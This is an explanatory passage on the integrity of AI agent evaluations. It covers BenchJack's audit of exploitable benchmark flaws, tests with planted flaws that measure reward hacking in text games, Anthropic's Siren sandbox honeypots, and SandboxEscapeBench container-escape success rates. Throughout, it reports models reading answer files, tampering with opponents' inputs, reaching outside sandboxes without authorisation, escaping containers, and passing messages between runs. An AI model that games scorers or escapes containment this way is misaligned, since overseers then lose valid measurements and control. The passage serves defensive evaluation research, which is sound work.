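Wang and colleagues, whose repairs failed to secure SWE-bench Verified, audited benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool they built that guides a coding agent through three steps. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, and where the scoring code handles anything that a tested model could influence. It then looks for eight kinds of flaws, using programs that search code for risky patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs the benchmark with it, because suspected flaws are hard to confirm by reading code and a high score from a program that solved nothing is strong evidence of one. Each exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

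The eight kinds come from reward hacking that other people had already reported. Each one involves a mistaken assumption:

| Pattern | What the designers assumed |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can't change the place where scoring happens |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can't reach the reference solution |
| Running untrusted input | Data from the agent can't act as a program inside the scorer |
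| Instructions aimed at a judge | A language-model judge won't obey text in a submission |
| Weak text matching | An answer that contains the expected words is correct |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Anything that passes the checks has done the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | Reports from the agent's side are accurate |
| Excessive permissions | Access that the task doesn't need does no harm |

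BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits got nearly perfect scores on all but AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one exploit to fit them all.

The total of 219 flaws is a limited measure of severity, because most of them affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but one could expose the whole benchmark. A benchmark with 30 single-task flaws may therefore be in better shape than a benchmark with one flaw that affects every task.

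After one round of repairs, BenchJack attacked the benchmarks again, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack and repair up to three times on four of the better-designed benchmarks, and the share fell from nearly 100 percent to less than 10 percent. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. Claude Code did both the attacks and the repairs, so both may have missed the same flaws.

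Wang and colleagues also turned the eight patterns into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. An audit can go out of date, because a later change to the software may reopen a hole. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up servers, probes its isolation again at every release. It also states that the setup is meant to stop accidental and opportunistic access, not a hostile model that attacks the kernel, which is useful to know when deciding which models to run on it.

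### Will an agent use a flaw?

In an ordinary benchmark, it is hard to tell whether an agent has used a flaw, because the evaluator may not know the flaw exists. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the flaws themselves. They put a layer of software between the agent and each of 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The layer gives the agent a small simulated file system to explore. It also checks every action the agent takes, so detecting a hack doesn't require a human reader or a language-model judge.

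The file system contains up to four planted flaws. In single-player games, the agent may find a file with the answer, or source code that shows a bug in how the game enforces its rules. In two-player games, it may find the opponent's private instructions, or a file that the opponent will read on its next turn. Twelve models played each game in series of three. Roth and colleagues counted a series as hacked if the model used a planted flaw at least once.

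| Model | Hidden answer | Bug in the rules | Reading the opponent's instructions | Altering what the opponent reads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

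GPT-5.4 had the lowest average and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, but a model's behaviour with one flaw did not reliably predict its behaviour with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs least, but altered the opponent's file far more than any other model did. The individual figures are also rough, because each model played only 25 series with planted bugs, five in each of five games. GPT-5.4's 28 percent is 7 of those 25 series, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 48 percent.

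In smaller experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder, as it did in Thaman's benchmark. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less.

The detector records what an agent did but not why. It counts any opening of the answer file as a hack, even though the game instructions don't prohibit reading files and an agent might open it while only looking around. In Tower of Hanoi, the planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a weak player might do by mistake. Roth and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think most of the hacks were deliberate. They quote reasoning in which models state the rules and then decide to break them. They also had three models play series of ten Wordle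 games with memory of the earlier games in the series, and a model that had opened the answer file once almost always did so again.

The repetition is good evidence that the models knew what the file was for. It is weaker evidence that they thought they were cheating, since the game had accepted the answer and a model might have concluded that reading the file was allowed. A score obtained from the answer file is invalid either way, so an evaluator who only wants a valid score doesn't need to know whether the models thought they were cheating. That question matters more to someone deciding how far to trust the model in other settings.

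Anthropic applied the same idea to sandboxes. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the tests used 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a stronger outer sandbox. The tasks didn't tell the models to leave or give them permission to.

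Siren separates reaching outside from using what is there, and counts use without reasonable authorisation as misaligned. Claude Mythos 5 showed such misaligned use in 25.8 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But those newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. The rate of reaching outside matters more for containment, because a sandbox is supposed to stop an agent from getting out, whatever it would do next.

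Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better. It found that describing the sandbox and its limits in the instructions, and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent. Adding a reporting tool and an automatic check on each action brought misaligned use down to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5 and zero for the other five models. O’Rahilly and Kaviani tuned the automatic check using Siren, so these measures may work less well in unfamiliar scenarios.

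### Can an agent leave a container?

The University of Oxford and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure agents' ability to escape containers, so its instructions tell the agent to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* describes its 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness planted in or around a container. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight are in the container runtime, which creates and runs containers, or in its settings. Six involve the host's operating system kernel. Some are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container more privileges than it needs, and others are published software flaws that an unpatched machine would still have.

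The researchers run each container inside a virtual machine set up for the test, so that an agent that escapes the container is still separated from the computer that runs the evaluation. They put a file containing a secret text in the virtual machine but outside the container, and the agent passes if it submits that text exactly.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) states that "the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target being tested". Otherwise, an agent may find it easier to attack the environment than the target. This happened during the development of SandboxEscapeBench, when models found four unplanned ways to get the secret, two through default login details for the virtual machine and two through kernel flaws other than the planted ones. Its developers blocked all four and now read transcripts of successful escapes to look for more.

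The outer layer may also fail against stronger models. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped a virtual machine three times, the last time through flaws it found itself.

Each model made five attempts at each scenario. The March models had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers later added four newer models with a limit of 100 million. The table gives average success rates for five of the 13 models:

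| Model | Token limit | Orchestration | Runtime | Kernel | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 5% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 73% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 75% | 37% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 30% | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 65% | 93% | 87% | 84% |

The low figures for orchestration don't mean that this layer is safer, because three of its four scenarios are in the two hardest of the five difficulty levels, while none of the runtime scenarios are. On the two easiest levels, which consist mostly of common configuration mistakes, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped every time.

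The March scores were out of date within weeks. Opus 4.5 had escaped at least once in 10 of the 18 scenarios, and Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, did so in all 18. Part of the gain may come from its much larger token limit. Its 14 failed attempts are weak evidence of its limits, because in each one the agent had broken its own sandbox and could not continue. Anthropic has since released several more Mythos models, but the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement now that a model has solved every scenario.

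Models succeeded considerably more often when they could use more tokens. Each tenfold increase in the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts in the original experiment cost only about a dollar. The trend is an average, and in some scenarios a model needed to do a minimum amount of work before it could succeed. The researchers therefore warn that finding no escapes at one token limit doesn't rule out a vulnerability.

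A model can also score low because it stops early. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 percent of attempts, well below the older GPT-5's rate. In 92.3 percent of its failures, it stopped before it ran out of tokens, often after asking for proof that it had authorisation. The score doesn't show whether it would have succeeded if it had continued.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 300 times in a sandbox and sees no escapes. If the agent has the same chance *p* of escaping in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening in *n* runs is

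(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find an upper bound on *p*, we set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives the escape rate that would produce a clean result only 5 percent of the time. When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 runs, it gives a bound of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. An agent that escaped in 1 percent of runs would get through 300 runs without an escape about 4.9 percent of the time.

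A bound of 1 percent is not very reassuring for a developer who runs many agents, since 10,000 runs at that rate would produce about 100 escapes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs. Small tests establish much less. When a model fails all five attempts at a SandboxEscapeBench scenario, the 95 percent interval for its success rate extends from 0 to 43 percent.

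Runs are seldom independent, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In 16 of the 18 scenarios, Opus 4.5 either always escaped or never did. If the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all the attempts at a task always ended the same way, the evaluator would have only 30 independent observations, and the bound would be about 10 percent. Agents can also share information. In OpenAI's tests in 2026, one agent's discovery helped many others, so a bound from agents working alone would not have applied to the group.

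The evaluator also has to notice the escapes. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search, conducted after the first one missed one of four incidents. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search provides much stronger evidence than the first, but it would miss an incident that left none of those signs in the transcript.

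The old bound doesn't hold for a new model, because *p* depends on the agent as well as the sandbox. One SandboxEscapeBench scenario uses a published flaw in a container runtime, and the flaw was the same for every model tested. The nine original models failed all 44 attempts, from which the rule of three would give a bound of about 7 percent. The four newer models, which had a larger token limit, succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts.

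Tests with planted flaws are also limited because the flaws are already known. The transcripts show models recalling published weaknesses and default login details from their training. Success therefore shows that a model can recognise and exploit a documented flaw. Recognition was part of the difficulty, since Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard scenarios roughly doubled when the researchers told it which weakness was present. A model that does badly might still find an undocumented flaw in some other component, as OpenAI's agents did in the package store. Removing all 18 weaknesses also doesn't show whether the environment has others.

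AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout in the March results exploited a previously disclosed vulnerability. AISI also keeps some scenarios private, which should make it harder for models to learn the answers from public material. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a separate public test, includes a default container with no deliberate weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from it, but that result covers only one old model. Evaluators can also use SandboxBench to test their own containers. According to its documentation, a "contained" result may mean either that the sandbox blocked the agent or that the agent never properly tried to escape.

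### Which leaks have tests

The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists six papers under escape and adversarial benchmarks. One of them, SandboxEval, tests the evaluation harness for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while it runs code written by a model. Leaks at lower levels of the machine get much less coverage.

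| Kind of leak | Public tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that a submission can influence | BenchJack, SandboxEval | Flaws that the auditor doesn't recognise |
| Answers and bugs within reach of an agent | Hack-Verifiable Environments | Anything but text games |
| False GPU speeds | KernelBench's tests of its own harness | Exploits nobody has reported |
| Container weaknesses | SandboxEscapeBench, SandboxBench | Mostly unknown flaws; escapes from virtual machines |
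| Routes for secret data | Three SandboxBench tasks | Messages between agents |
| Simulator faults and rounding errors | Comparisons built for particular cases | A standard test for other environments |
| Processor timing and Rowhammer | Tests of chips and memory | Whether an AI agent could exploit the fault |

BenchShield complements these tests by examining whether an agent exploited a flaw in a particular run.

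The routes for secret data resemble the covert channels in Lampson's paper, and one of the SandboxBench tasks is named after those channels. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three tasks, with hints. But the scorer checks only whether the secret appears in the agent's output, so a pass doesn't prove which route the secret took. None of the tests in the table examines whether agents in separate runs can leave each other messages, although agents did this in both OpenAI's and AISI's tests in 2026.

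SandboxEscapeBench excludes hardware side channels because they need "specialised equipment and timing conditions" that would be hard to standardise. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to run on many machines. Vulnerability to Rowhammer varies between memory modules, so an agent's failure on one computer would be little evidence that it would fail on another.

An evaluator can instead test the hardware directly, as Kim and colleagues did with memory and TREVEX does with processors. Such a test can find a fault even if no current agent could exploit it. But it doesn't show how likely an agent is to try, or whether it would succeed, and none of the public tests described here measures either. No hardware attacks by agents have been recorded, partly because no one has tested for them.

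### Running the answer somewhere else

One general way to test for leaks without a list of known flaws is to run the agent's finished answer on a second implementation of the same abstraction, such as a different runtime, proof checker or, for a simulated task, physics engine. A correct answer should pass on both because it relies only on what the two implementations have in common. An answer that relies on a leak will often fail on one of them. For example, Wafer's faulty GPU kernel would have crashed on the newer version of AMD's software even if nobody at Wafer had known about the memory limit.

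If each of two implementations wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100, and their faults are independent, only one bad answer in 10,000 will pass both. The faults aren't independent if the implementations are two robot platforms that both use PhysX, or two checkers that an adversary has studied, as Kumar's false proof in Lean showed. Testing against two implementations is therefore more reliable if the second is held out, so that the agent can't examine it or practise against it.

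A test in a second environment can also reject good answers. Thompson's evolved circuit performed worse on a second chip, and a GPU kernel tuned for one processor may be slow on another. A disagreement between environments therefore doesn't prove reward hacking unless the task required an answer that works everywhere.

Rerunning an answer on a second implementation can't detect a bad objective or a copied answer. The CoastRunners boat would score well by circling in any faithful copy of the game, and a bug fix copied from the project's history works on every machine. Rerunning doesn't help with containment either, because an agent that escapes does so before there is an answer to rerun.
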